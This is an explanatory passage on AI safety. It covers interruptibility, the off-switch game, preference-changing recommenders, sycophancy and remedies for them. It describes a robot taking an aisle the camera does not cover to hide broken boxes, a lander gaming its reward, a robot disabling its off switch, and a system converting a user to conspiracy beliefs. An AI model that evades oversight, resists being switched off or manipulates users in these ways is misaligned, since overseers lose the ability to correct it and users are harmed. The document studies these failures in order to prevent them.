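Safe interruptibility assumes that the robot already has the right reward, so it has nothing to learn from an interruption. Methods such as RLIF assume the opposite and deliberately penalise interventions. RLIF uses an off-policy algorithm, but this doesn't remove the incentive to avoid the supervisor, because the penalty of −1 is part of $r$, which appears in all three targets above.

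Suppose a warehouse robot has a loose grip and breaks a box on 20 of every 100 trips. A supervisor watches through a camera and stops the robot whenever a box breaks. The last column adds a penalty of 1 for each broken box that a later stock check finds.

| Behaviour | Broken boxes per 100 trips | Stops | Reward from stops alone | Reward with stock check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 | 20 | −20 | −40 |
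| Grips more firmly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes an aisle that the camera doesn't cover | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

If the reward counts only stops, the robot earns the same for fixing the fault as for hiding it. Pronovost and colleagues' lander stayed in the air because its reward had the same gap. If the firmer grip also slows the robot and loses it 5 points per 100 trips, hiding the fault earns more. With the stock check, the firm grip scores higher, at −5 against −20 for the hidden aisle, because the robot can't avoid the check by choosing another route.

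### The off-switch game

An agent might accept being stopped if it treated the stop as information about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure how much a planned action is worth to them. The robot can act at once and prevent the person from stopping it, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off, an outcome worth 0 to them.

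Let $U$ be the action's unknown value to the person and $\pi^H(U)$ the probability that they allow it. The robot's incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the person always judges correctly, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and that waiting is strictly better in expectation if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

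People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the person in the example judges correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $10q-4$, so it beats acting only if $q$ is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone more reliable than its own plan. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan therefore needs a person who is right more than 95% of the time. A larger possible loss lowers this threshold. If the bad outcome were −100, this 95%-sure robot should wait for anyone who is right at least 66% of the time.

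Sometimes ignoring the person is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also ignore an adult. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies can help, but it also makes the robot less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people have limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but not always sufficient.

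The game covers a single decision in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the same thing another way, it might disable the switch first and find out afterwards. The argument also doesn't apply to a robot trained simply to maximise a penalty-based reward, because that robot treats being stopped as a loss to avoid and has no uncertainty about its goal that a stop could resolve.

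### When the person's preferences change

The off-switch game assumes that the person has a fixed preference for the robot to discover. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for when using it changes what people want. In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead does better by converting him, since the total over three steps is $-100+100+100=100$.

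Planning less far ahead would prevent this conversion but can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait raises engagement now and costs trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a serious flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
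| The person at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so any influence that ends in approval pays |
| The person at the start | The system holds them to views they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It can't help them to develop better preferences than that |
| The person at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
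| The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version, all of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Manipulation is hard to define because teaching and therapy also change people's preferences, and many people seek them out for that reason. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers as in Bob's case could describe a welcome change, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to tell which kind of influence is legitimate.

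A chatbot could also change how people feel about talking to other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect in studies that compared an AI designed to affirm people's views with a neutral one. A company that rewards a chatbot for return visits would then be rewarding it partly for making human interaction less appealing.

### Remedies

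**Feedback after the outcome.** *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking evaluators for feedback only after they have seen the results of the chatbot's advice. Since waiting for real outcomes is slow, a model simulates them, for example by showing whether a product the user bought meets their needs. The chatbot then gains less by raising false hopes. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a user who arrived at the airport without a ticket would be unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

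Hindsight works less well against the subtler tactic of talking the user out of the trip, because a user who stays home may never learn that the weather was fine. It fails completely if the system has changed what the person wants. Bob, for example, would approve of his conversion in hindsight because he would by then be a believer. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, although it should help against flattery that people later regret.

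People who don't supply the training signal can notice what users reward by mistake, as OpenAI's testers partly did. *SAGE* (2026) describes an attempt to make such checks binding for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The company optimises the chatbot's instructions mainly for how many users return, but rejects any version that does worse on separate safety or sycophancy tests. Clinicians also review the candidate versions. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

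Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such checks need to include conversations like those with the most susceptible users, since a general test can miss harm that affects 2% of people. The results also suggest keeping at least one check out of training, because a model that trains on whatever passes a filter can learn behavior that the filter misses. Shapira and colleagues instead change the training, adding the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. The penalty addresses only agreement with false beliefs, and the developer has to know which beliefs are false.

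A developer can also try to remove the incentive to influence or avoid feedback. Hiding a user's history and personal traits from a chatbot would make it harder for the chatbot to target susceptible people, but it would also make answers less personal, and users reveal a lot in their messages anyway. For robots, Safe Sarsa removes the incentive to avoid interruptions, but it learns nothing from them. Human-gated DAgger, which only copies the supervisor's corrections, also gives a robot no incentive to take the aisle without a camera. But it can't learn from a supervisor who only presses stop, which is the case penalties were meant to cover.
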